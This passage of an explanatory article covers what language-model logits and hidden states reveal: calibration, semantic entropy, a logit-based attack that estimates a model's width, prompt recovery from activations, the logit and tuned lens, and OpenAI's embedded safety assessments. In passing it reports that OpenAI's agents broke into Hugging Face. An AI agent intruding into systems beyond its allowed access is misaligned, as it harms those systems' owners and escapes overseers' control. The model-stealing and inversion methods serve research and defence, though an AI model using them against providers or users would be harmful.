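| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 | 74.0% to 79.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 | 67.7% to 73.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 | 81.4% to 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 | 49.5% to 58.1% |
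| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 | 73.0% to 74.5% |

All six assistants answered more questions correctly than their base versions, but their probabilities were less reliable. Most of this loss of reliability came from post-training rather than from the template.

Asking the model how sure it is doesn't solve the problem. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had the assistants state a percentage for each of the four options separately, the errors were between 41 and 71 points. The models were also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's, by an average of 16 points with one method and 27 with another. Presenting the model's answer as the user's therefore reduces the overconfidence without retraining.

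Scoring rules are a likely cause. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. A blind guess among four options earns a point a quarter of the time, so training for a high score favours guessing.

Reinforcement learning can improve calibration if the reward also depends on the model's stated confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model state a confidence q and subtracts a penalty from the usual reward for correctness. The penalty is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. If a model is right 60 percent of the time, its average penalty is 0.4 when it always claims certainty and 0.24, the lowest possible, when it always says 60 percent. In the paper's experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while the new reward improved it with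 little effect on accuracy.

*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes *temperature scaling*, the usual way to correct a model's probabilities after training. A developer chooses the temperature at which the probabilities best fit a set of questions with known answers. This leaves the ranking of the tokens unchanged, so it can correct general overconfidence but can't distinguish a false answer from a true one with the same logits.

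### Different words for the same fact

Even well-calibrated token probabilities are hard to use for answers longer than one token, because they depend on wording as well as meaning. A model asked when a museum opened may put nearly all its probability on answers that mean 1912, but divide it between "In 1912" and "It opened in 1912". In 2023, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed *semantic entropy*, which measures uncertainty about the meaning instead. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed it into a test for made-up answers in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024).

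*HalluScan* (2026) describes a procedure in which the tester samples K answers to the same question and a second model compares them in pairs. Answers that imply each other go into the same group. The tester uses each group's share of the answers as the probability of its meaning, then computes the entropy over the groups.

Suppose five of ten answers are "In 1912", four are "It opened in 1912" and one is "In 1921". The entropy over the three wordings is 0.94. The first two wordings mean the same thing, so grouping the answers by meaning gives shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and a semantic entropy of 0.33. Grouping is harder when one answer is more specific than another. "Queens, New York" implies "New York City", but the reverse isn't true, so a test that requires implication in both directions would count these two answers about Feynman's birthplace as different facts.

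The medical review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that semantic entropy was consistently better than token-level confidence at identifying wrong answers. But it can't detect every false statement. Farquhar and colleagues used it to detect *confabulations*, wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so another sample might well give a different answer. If a model has learned a false date and repeats it in all ten samples, the semantic entropy is 0. *Semantic Energy* (2025) cites this kind of failure to capture the model's own uncertainty as a reason to use logits instead of probabilities. Token entropy has a similar weakness. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a fluent falsehood can be highly probable at every step when it follows a familiar pattern.

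### Why logits reveal the model's width

Logits also contain information about the model itself. A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, but the program computes all their logits by multiplying the unembedding matrix W_U by the final residual stream, a vector of d numbers. The model's *width*, d, is usually only a few thousand.

Suppose a model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens, whose lists in W_U are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If the final stream is (2, 3), the logits are 2, 3 and 5, and if it is (4, 1), they are 4, 1 and 5. The third logit is always the sum of the other two, so every possible set of logits would lie on one plane in a three-dimensional plot. An outsider who saw enough sets would notice the plane and conclude that the width is 2.

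*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) describes an attack that estimates a model's width from its logits. The attacker sends many random prompts, puts the logits for each into one row of a table, and counts how many independent directions the rows vary in. Rounding adds a little variation in every direction, so the attacker looks for the point where the variation drops sharply. For Pythia 1.4B, the drop came almost exactly at 2,048, the true width. For a model with a width of 768, the attack gave 757.

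The attacker needs logits for more tokens than the model's width, but not for the whole vocabulary. Finding the width is also a first step towards recovering the last layer's weights. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes that providers hide the width by changing the logits slightly, while keeping the model's text usable.

Someone who has W_U can calculate the final stream, after the last normalization, from the logits of enough tokens. Those logits therefore contain all the information in the normalized final stream, including any that is unrelated to the next word. Researchers have also proved that, under certain conditions, output distributions identify the prompt.

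### Facts nobody asked about

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) at Apple investigated how much of this survives in a short list of logits. They worked with vision-language models, which take an image along with the text, and prompted them to say in one word whether a particular object was in the image. An ideal answer needs one bit of information, yes or no. The researchers then trained linear probes to predict other facts about the image from what the model had computed.

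Their first dataset, CLEVR, has artificial scenes of three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours, two sizes and two materials. They used 2,400 of these images, along with blurred or noisy versions. The second, MSCOCO, has ordinary photographs. They kept all questions about one image together when they split the data, so no probe was tested on an image from its training set.

The probes used one of three inputs. The first was the residual stream at whichever layer worked best. The second was a series of scores from the *tuned lens*, which uses a trained correction to turn each layer's activations into provisional logits. The third was the final logits of the k tokens that scored highest anywhere in the training data, for various values of k.

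The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on CLEVR. The first three columns of figures give the probes' accuracy on the object in the question, averaged so that each colour, shape or size counts equally. The last column gives the average error in the number of other objects, so lower is better.

| Input to the probe | Colour | Shape | Size | Error in number of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
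| None (baseline) | 12% | 33% | 50% | 2.00 |
| Residual stream, best layer | 85% | 100% | 89% | 0.60 |
| Tuned lens, two tokens at every layer | 62% | 93% | 81% | 1.13 |
| Final logits, top 2 | 14% | 37% | 56% | 1.78 |
| Final logits, all spellings of "yes" and "no" | 36% | 54% | 65% | 1.67 |
| Final logits, as many as the model has layers | 84% | 87% | 73% | 1.51 |
| Final logits, twice as many | 85% | 98% | 81% | 1.27 |
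| Final logits, 15 times as many | 85% | 100% | 87% | 0.84 |
| The same tokens, but only 20 values visible | 48% | 64% | 67% | 1.55 |

The top two logits, effectively those of "Yes" and "No", contain little beyond the answer. With 30 to 40 logits, about as many as the model has layers, the probe identified the colour almost as well as it did from the residual stream. With twice as many, its input was the same size as the tuned-lens input, which requires white-box access. The probe then did as well as or better than with the tuned lens on the object in question, but the tuned lens was more informative about the other objects. LLaVA-7B and Llama-3.2-11B showed the same general pattern.

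Probes could have scored highly on shape and colour by picking up words from the prompt, since the question always named the shape and usually one other property, as in "yellow sphere". Fedzechkina and colleagues therefore analysed properties that the question left out, such as the size of a "blue cylinder". Probes predicted these less accurately than properties in the question, but still did well when given about half as many logits as the model has layers.

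In a cleaner test using the photographs, the researchers removed every question about people and trained a probe to tell whether a person was in the picture. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the probe was right 50 percent of the time when given the top two logits, which is no better than guessing. Its accuracy rose to 73 percent with twice as many logits as the model has layers and to 92 percent with 13 times as many, compared with 94 percent from the residual stream. So when the model answers a question about a bicycle, the scores of several hundred words it doesn't write are usually enough to tell whether the picture also includes a person.

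Most outsiders see far fewer logits. To imitate commercial services, the researchers kept the 20 highest logits for each answer and set all the others to the lowest visible value. The person probe then reached 58 percent for Qwen3-VL-8B and Llama-3.2-11B, and 62 percent for LLaVA-7B. The colour probe did better relative to its baseline of 12 percent, reaching 36 to 56 percent. The top 20 logits therefore leak information, but much less than several hundred do. In tests on two CLEVR properties, 100 labelled queries were enough to beat guessing, and the gains levelled off at around 5,000.

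The researchers tested three open models of 7 to 11 billion weights on one-word answers to yes-or-no questions about images. They used colours and shapes in place of facts that might matter, such as a person's ethnicity, which they didn't test. Longer answers would give a probe more positions to use, but the scores at those positions would also depend on the words already in the text. The probes also don't show whether the model used any of this information to answer.

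### Which providers return probabilities

Anyone who runs an open model can get as many scores per token as they like. Customers of closed models can get only the scores the provider makes available, and access varies.

OpenAI's current developer reference lists an option that adds logprobs to the output text. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a thread on the company's forum, one customer posted a working request to GPT-4.1 nano for 20 alternatives per token. With newer models, requests for logprobs can fail when reasoning is switched on, with an error message that reasoning models don't support them.

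Customers who tested the service in spring 2026 reported in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* that GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3-Codex and 5.4 returned the logprob of the chosen token when reasoning was set to "none". GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives, but requesting two or more from the other models caused server errors. A later test got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4. According to OpenAI's guide to its current models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept the "none" setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. If logprobs still require that setting, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't return them.

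Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* explains how to get between 1 and 20 alternatives per token through Vertex AI, its cloud service. Customers report that this no longer works for newer models. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, one customer describes the day requests to the previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro began to fail. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, the user J_Kvt reports getting no alternatives from either model, though Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. In *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, another customer reports finding no setting for them in Google's newer programming interface.

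Without logprobs, a customer can estimate probabilities by sending the same prompt many times and counting the answers. This works for the most likely tokens, but measuring one with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would take tens of thousands of requests. The customer can also run the finished text through an open model and read that model's probabilities. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that these numbers measure the open model's uncertainty, which may differ from that of the model that wrote the text.

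## Recovering a prompt from a model's internal state

Anyone who runs a model can save the activations that produce its logits. In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly general conditions, a transformer loses no information about the prompt. In principle, the whole prompt can be recovered exactly from a single list of numbers, the residual stream at the last position after the last layer. Researchers have often assumed that part of the prompt is lost, because attention blends many positions together and layer normalization discards the original scale of each list.

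### Why two prompts don't share a state

A function is *injective* if different inputs always give different outputs. Doubling a number is injective, but squaring isn't, because 2 and −2 both give 4. If r(s; θ) is the final state at the last position when a model with weights θ processes prompt s, the theorem is

s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ), with probability 1

for all prompts up to the model's maximum length.

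The theorem requires that each position take input only from itself and earlier positions, as in the models described so far. Every operation must also be *real-analytic*, a strong form of smoothness in which a power series reproduces the function exactly around any point. Exponentials qualify, as does GELU, a smooth curve that many feed-forward blocks use, but setting negative numbers to zero doesn't, because its graph has a corner. Training must start from random weights drawn from a continuous distribution and run for a finite number of steps of *gradient descent*, which repeatedly moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The step sizes must lie between 0 and 1. The theorem is stated for ordinary gradient descent, but developers of large models usually train with modified forms, such as Adam.

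A model with only one weight, w, illustrates the proof. Suppose it turns prompt A into w² and prompt B into 3w. The two prompts produce the same value only if w² = 3w, so w must be 0 or 3. A number drawn at random from a continuous range has probability 0 of being either.

With billions of weights, the collisions form thin surfaces instead of single points, but the argument is the same. For any two prompts, Nikolaou and colleagues look at the squared distance between their final states as a function of the weights:

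h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that has no volume. One choice of weights that separates the two prompts is therefore enough to rule out the function being zero everywhere, and the proof constructs such a choice by hand. If the prompts differ in their last token, the proof switches off the rest of the network, leaving the final state as that token's embedding plus its position embedding. If they differ earlier, it sets one attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first token that differs. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts up to a given length, so the sets of weights that fail to separate them still have no volume when combined.

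Training could undo this if it moved many different starting weights to values that produce a collision. For example, if the error for a single weight θ is θ²/2, its slope is θ. A step of size 1 moves the weight to θ − θ = 0, wherever it started. A step of size 0.1 moves it to 0.9θ, so different starting weights stay different. Nikolaou and colleagues show that, for a transformer, steps of the permitted sizes can't squeeze a region with volume into a set with none, so the probability of a collision remains zero after any finite number of steps.

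A programmer can still create a collision on purpose, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. The theorem also sets no minimum distance, so two states could differ only in the fiftieth decimal place, which no computer would store.

### Looking for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues measured how far apart the states are in practice. They ran 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, Python code and a large mixed collection of text through GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Phi-4-mini and TinyStories models. They then compared the last-position states for every pair of prompts, about 5 billion pairs. They counted a distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found none. The table gives the smallest distance between any two prompts' states for four of the models.

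| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories 33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

Random prompts are rarely similar, so the researchers also ran a harder test. They took the ten prompts with the closest states and extended each with every possible next token. They reported comparing more than 343 billion pairs of the resulting states per model. GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B again produced no collisions.

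Quantizing the weights breaks the theorem's assumptions because rounding isn't smooth, but it didn't cause collisions in the tests. In three models, the smallest distance in the last layer grew by a factor of 1.5 to 2.1 with 4-bit weights and 2.4 to 5.2 with 8-bit weights.

### Recovering the prompt one token at a time

Even when only one prompt fits a state, finding it by trying every prompt is infeasible, because GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, avoids this search by using one layer's states at every token position, not just the last one.

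Suppose someone has a model's weights and the three states it computed for "The soup was". The first state depends only on the first token, so SIPIT runs the model on one candidate after another, perhaps "A", then "My", then "The", until the computed state matches the recorded one. The match shows that the prompt begins with "The". The second state depends only on the first two tokens, so SIPIT keeps "The" and tries candidates for the second position until "soup" gives a match. It finds "was" the same way. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, this takes at most T × V trials, or about a million for 20 tokens in GPT-2.

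SIPIT usually has to try far fewer tokens, because it calculates how a small change in the candidate's embedding would bring the computed state closer to the recorded one, and uses this to choose which token to try next. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, ten of which were random strings, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's states in an average of 28 seconds. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took 65 minutes. With 4-bit versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, SIPIT recovered all of 50 ten-token prompts, trying only about 0.2 percent of the vocabulary at each position.

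SIPIT can recover the right token from a slightly inaccurate recorded state, as long as the error is less than half the distance between the two closest candidate states at that position. If those two are 0.4 apart, for example, the right token is still the nearest when the error is below 0.2. This tolerance is useful because a busy server can compute slightly different numbers for the same prompt, as the Feynman test showed.

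The theorem still guarantees that the state at the last position alone corresponds to a unique prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues have no efficient way to find that prompt.

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, July 2026) describes a different search, tested on GPT-2 Small. The program starts with an embedding and adjusts its numbers freely until the resulting state is close to the recorded one. It then looks up the nearest real tokens and tests them in order. On ten-token prompts from web pages, it recovered 66.9 percent completely. With twice as many adjustment steps and five times as many candidate tokens, this rose to 97.5 percent. Most failures involved common function words, whose embeddings lie close together, while names and other words with more content rarely caused failures.

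SIPIT recovers prompts better than Słowikowski and Majewski's newer method. On the same 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered everything and took 0.65 seconds per token, compared with 18 to 31 seconds for the newer method. The newer method adds a way to detect errors without knowing the original text. After a wrong token, the computed states no longer match the recorded ones, and by the end of a prompt the accumulated mismatch is about ten billion times larger than in a correct recovery.

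These results are a problem for systems that treat activations as anonymous. In *split inference*, for example, a phone runs the first layers of a model and sends only the activations to a server, so the text never leaves the phone. A server operator who has the weights could still recover the text. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that a company that stores or transmits these states is handling its users' text. They contrast this with a 2024 paper in which Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a model's weights don't contain personal data. That argument was about training text, not the states a model computes from a user's prompt.

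### From probabilities back to a prompt

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, September 2026) showed that the next-token distribution also identifies the prompt. Softmax keeps only the differences between logits, so two prompts share a distribution only if their logits differ by the same amount for every token. Under the conditions of the original theorem, this also has probability zero.

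Hu and colleagues needed the result to study *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that never mentions it. In a typical experiment, researchers instruct one model to love cats and have it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers may then start to prefer cats too. Hu and colleagues asked whether the hidden instruction could be worked out from the numbers. For a candidate instruction s, they measure how surprising the responses would be to the same model under that instruction. The average over all possible responses is

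loss(s) = entropy of the original distribution + KL(original distribution ‖ distribution under s)

where KL, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only if they are identical. The first term doesn't depend on s. Since no other instruction gives the same distributions, only the original one makes the second term zero.

In practice, nobody can search all possible instructions, and a real dataset is only a sample. Hu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate 10,000 number sequences for each of four animals, then searched for instructions with a low loss. Their method identified the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts, while the best older method did so in seven. The average loss was 0.410 for the original instructions, 0.437 for the recovered ones and 0.523 for an empty instruction. For the cat data, the search produced an instruction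 describing an assistant with "a profound love for cats", which matches the original's meaning but not its wording.

### How much the state holds

The state is far larger than the token it leads to. Take a model with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B. Choosing one token from this vocabulary conveys at most

log₂ 128,256 ≈ 17 bits

If the program saves the residual stream at one position after every layer, with 16 bits per number, the record takes up

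32 × 4,096 × 16 = 2,097,152 bits

or about 2.1 million, more than 120,000 times as much. The keys and values that Llama 3.1 8B stores for each token add another million or so.

The weights and the prompt determine the state, so most of these stored bits add no information about the input. A ten-token prompt contains at most 170 bits, so the 2.1 million bits at its last position can't contain more than 170 bits about which prompt it was. The rest are results the model computed from the prompt. This computation can make the information easier to use. For example, a linear probe may be able to tell from a middle layer whether a verb's subject is singular or plural, even if it couldn't tell from the token integers.

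The same arithmetic limits the theorem, which applies to exact real numbers. After the last layer, the state at one position is 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits, so it can have at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ different values. There are more possible prompts of 3,863 tokens, about 2⁶⁵⁵⁵⁰, so some of them must have the same final state, whatever the weights are. Llama 3.1 8B accepts prompts more than 30 times as long. Nearly all of the prompts in this count are random strings that no one would type. For ordinary text on a real computer, the proof doesn't strictly apply, so the evidence that states don't collide comes from the tests. SIPIT avoids this particular limit because it uses a separate state for every token.

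### Complete data without an explanation

The theorem holds even before training. A model with random weights might continue "The soup was" with gibberish, but its final state preserves the whole prompt just as a trained model's does. Preserving the prompt therefore can't explain why the trained model writes "hot". SIPIT doesn't explain it either, because it recovers the input and never uses the logits.

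Nikolaou and colleagues see injectivity as a sound basis for probing and for causal analysis. They point out that if a probe fails to find something about the prompt, the information is still in the state. But injectivity also makes a successful probe less informative. If the state contains everything about the prompt, a powerful enough probe could find any property that follows from the prompt, including those the model never uses.

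In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested how much a researcher can learn from complete data. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran early Apple and Atari machines and that engineers understand completely. They recorded the state of all 3,510 transistors while the chip started the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Then they analysed the recordings with standard neuroscience methods, as if they didn't know how the chip worked.

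In one test, Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling some of the rest stopped only one game, because they belonged to small general-purpose circuits, such as adders, that the game happened to need at that point. A researcher might have wrongly concluded from this result that the chip had a transistor specific to Donkey Kong. Other transistors switched on and off in step with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although they had no direct role in setting it. Jonas and Kording also analysed the wiring, the correlations between transistors, the average activity of different regions and the main patterns in the whole recording. Some of those patterns matched real signals, including the chip's clock.

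The analyses found real regularities, but none revealed what an engineer would consider an explanation of how a 6502 is organised. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends numbers from small stores called registers through a unit that does arithmetic.

A language model is in some ways harder to analyse than the chip. It has billions of weights, and there is no engineer's diagram to show what an analysis missed. Nobody designed it in modules, so it may not be organised as tidily as the chip. But researchers can run better experiments on a model than Jonas and Kording ran on the chip. They can choose millions of inputs instead of three games. They can also replace an activation with one from another prompt and predict the new output, which is a much stricter test than disabling a part. The chip study shows that common analyses can fail even with perfect data, but not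 that every analysis will.

In a February 2025 ruling on credit scoring (case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union addressed a related question about what counts as explaining an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as a poor credit risk. EU data protection law entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

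The court held that a company doesn't meet this duty by handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. The court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the authority or court in charge, which then weighs the two sides' interests. The ruling sets a standard for explanations to the people affected. A technical auditor may still need the algorithm to check whether such an explanation is true.

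### Who can record the state

Methods that make parts of the state readable still start from a record of it. The company that runs a model can always create one. Anyone who downloads an open model can too, if they have the hardware to run it. For Llama 3.1 8B, the weights alone take up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and the largest open models need several expensive GPUs. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), an American research service based at Northeastern University, runs large open models for researchers who don't have such equipment. A user writes a short program that specifies which activations to save or change, sends it to the service and gets the results back.

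None of this works for closed models, whose weights stay with the company, so outsiders can study them only on the company's terms. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to its systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations for the first pilots.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe each organisation's own arrangements. The newsletter thezvi quotes OpenAI's terms for all four organisations, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a report by TechCrunch, lists the material Apollo will get. The table combines these sources.

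| Assessor | Task | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone could detect it | Six people for four months; code, datasets, training runs with available reasoning, queries to unfinished versions of models | OpenAI selects the employees they may talk to |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs | Researchers who analyse model internals with Goodfire's own software | The main audience is OpenAI's staff |
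| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, its transcripts and monitoring records | Covers only that run; a second assessment is not yet agreed |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; a handful of models with their unedited reasoning, including at least one internal model | May not publish results on internal models |

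Of the four tasks, only Goodfire's involves analyzing model internals. The other three mainly involve text, such as answers, written reasoning and records of earlier tests.

OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. OpenAI can also ask for cuts in the published reports, and Apollo can say publicly how those cuts affect its conclusions. If Apollo's researchers learn something from talking to an OpenAI employee, they can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently.

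Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce can request further access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse, and will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee will receive the full report. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mikita Balesni, who had recently left OpenAI, said in a statement quoted by thezvi that he had watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all, since Altman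 had already made his promise. The newsletter adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that the company has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate.

OpenAI replied to NPR that there are no standards for such assessments yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that researchers at Nightingale had warned that the limits could leave Apollo without a definitive finding.

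More access would also mean more material to examine. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to Mother Jones, they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents because there was so much text to review. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the results from these agents often lacked key details or were wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The records they reviewed were in ordinary language, and a model's internal states would take up far more space. A thousand tokens of text take up a few kilobytes, while the residual streams for those tokens, saved after each of 32 layers in a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, would take up about 262 megabytes.

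## Watching a prediction form layer by layer

The simplest way to make a saved activation readable is to apply the last step of the forward pass early. The *logit lens* applies the final normalization, the unembedding matrix W_U and softmax to h, the residual stream after any earlier layer:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

The result is a ranked list of tokens, as if the model had to predict the next token without its remaining layers.

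The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, using a version of GPT-2 with 48 layers. The post describes a typical progression from nonsense to words of roughly the right kind, and then to better guesses. The table shows what this might look like for the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" in a model with 32 layers. The tokens and percentages are invented.

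| After layer | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Garland, 3% | ade, 2% | the, 2% |
| 10 | the, 9% | lights, 6% | London, 4% |
| 18 | London, 14% | Italy, 12% | Rome, 11% |
| 24 | Rome, 47% | Italy, 13% | Milan, 6% |
| 32 | Rome, 91% | Florence, 2% | the, 1% |

In one of nostalgebraist's examples, the input ended with "model with 175". The top token in the middle layers was "million", and by the last layer it was a comma. The text actually continued with "billion".

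The lens can work because each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, so a pattern of numbers tends to keep its meaning from one layer to the next. Training also usually penalizes large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

Using the lens requires little beyond storage. In *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) save the stream while the model generates text and apply the lens afterwards. For 1,500 tokens from a model the size of Llama 3.1 70B, the saved streams take up about 2 gigabytes.

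### Coordinates that change with depth

A model doesn't have to use the same coordinates in every layer. Suppose a model has a width of 2 and three tokens, whose lists in W_U are (1, 0) for "hot", (0, 1) for "cold" and (−1, −1) for "salty". Leaving out normalization, a stream of (3, 1) gives logits of 3, 1 and −4, so "hot" has a probability of 88 percent. Suppose an early layer stores the same information rotated by a quarter turn, as (−1, 3), and a later layer turns it back. The model's output is unchanged, but the logit lens at the early layer gives logits of −1, 3 and −2, so "cold" has a probability of 98 percent there.

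Real models have this problem to different degrees. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Nora Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In one version of GPT-Neo, the readouts made no sense before layer 21. In *Lenses*, a page from a university course, Goswami and Bompilwar (2024) explain Belrose's further finding that even in GPT models, the lens favours certain words at intermediate layers much more than the final output does.

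Belrose and colleagues proposed the *tuned lens*, which adds a trained correction for each layer ℓ, consisting of a matrix A and a list of numbers b:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ))

Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts A and b to make the resulting distribution as close as possible, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, to the model's final output distribution. In the example above, the trained A would turn (−1, 3) back into (3, 1). According to the method's software documentation, *Tuned Lens*, the correction can undo rotations, shifts and stretches between layers.

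The correction can also learn to perform some of the later layers' computation. Take the prompt "The currency of the country where the Colosseum stands is the". Suppose the model has identified "Italy" by a middle layer, and later layers use this to produce "euro". The correction at the middle layer is trained to match the final distribution, in which "euro" is the most likely token, so it scores better if it converts the pattern for "Italy" into the pattern for "euro" than if it leaves "Italy" readable. A researcher would then see "euro" at a layer where the model had only identified the country. A is large enough to learn many such shortcuts, with almost 17 million entries per layer in a model with a width of 4,096.

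The tuned lens is therefore best understood as a probe. It measures how well the final output can be predicted from a layer, which is useful for finding the layer at which the necessary information is present. It is less suitable for finding intermediate steps, which researchers can look for with the newer Jacobian lens.

### Why models miscount letters

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy et al., 2026) uses probes, the logit lens and interventions to study why language models are bad at counting letters. The task is awkward for a model because its input consists of tokens. If "apple" is a single token, the model receives one integer and can count the letters only if it learned the spelling during training.

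The researchers tested six base models with 2 to 9 billion weights from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families, along with the assistant version of each. They used prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and took the most likely next token as the answer. The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often in the 10,000 prompts, so random guessing would be right 33 percent of the time. The base models did about that well, and most of the assistant versions reached around 40 percent. The Qwen and Gemma base models nearly always answered "1", while the Llama base models spread their answers almost evenly.

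Linear probes could nevertheless find the correct count, whether the model's own answer was right or wrong. Datta and colleagues trained a separate probe for each letter and layer, and tested it on words outside its training data. At the last token of the word, the probes were more than 80 percent accurate in most layers of every model.

However, the model makes its prediction at the end of the prompt, so the count has to get there from the word. In Qwen2.5-3B, probes for the letters within a single token were more than 90 percent accurate in the early layers. At the last token of the prompt, probes for the whole word stayed below 80 percent accuracy in every layer. Some of the information is apparently lost or becomes harder to read on the way.

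This loss can't fully explain accuracy close to guessing, so Datta and colleagues used the logit lens to see what happened next. They selected about 100 prompts that the model got wrong and calculated

gap = P(model's answer) − P(correct count)

before each attention block and each feed-forward block. The change from one point to the next shows how much the block in between widened the gap. The table gives the average increase in percentage points for the last blocks of two models.

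| Block | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward, second-to-last layer | 4 | Almost none |
| Attention, last layer | 9 | 0.2 |
| Feed-forward, last layer | 8 | 7.5 |

Datta and colleagues conclude that these late blocks suppress the correct answer. But the gap between the wrong and correct answers can also widen when the correct answer becomes more likely. Suppose the lens gives "1" a probability of 30 percent and the correct "2" a probability of 25 percent. If a later block raises them to 55 and 30 percent, the gap grows from 5 to 25 points even though "2" has gained. Also, since the model got all the selected prompts wrong, the gap has to be positive at the end. The last layers of a model tend to sharpen its predictions, so the gap would be expected to increase late even if they only amplified a wrong answer that was already ahead.

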